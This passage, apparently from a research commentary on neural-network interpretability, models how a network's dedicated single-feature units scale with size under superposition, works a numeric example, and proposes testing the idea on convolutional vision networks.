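while the sum of all the *s*ᵣ stays below a limit proportional to *N*. The logarithm means that separating a feature further brings less and less benefit. The best solution gives *s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 to features up to a cut-off rank *r*₀ and nothing to the rest, which remain in superposition. The cut-off grows as *N*^(1/β).

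For example, with β = 2 and a budget of 100, the cut-off is 11. Quadrupling the budget to 400 raises the cut-off only to 21, because much of the increase goes to features that already stand out. For the fifth most important feature, *s* rises from 3.8 to 16.6. A larger network would therefore have more units that each stand for one feature, and those units would be cleaner, but they would make up a smaller share of its units.

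The exponents don't test this explanation, because β can take whatever value fits them (between about 1.4 and 2). A better test is the prediction that recurring units become more selective while the others don't, and the results agree with it. But all the vision models in the study were transformers, so someone would need to repeat the experiment on convolutional networks of different sizes to tell whether their share of single-concept units also shrinks as they grow.
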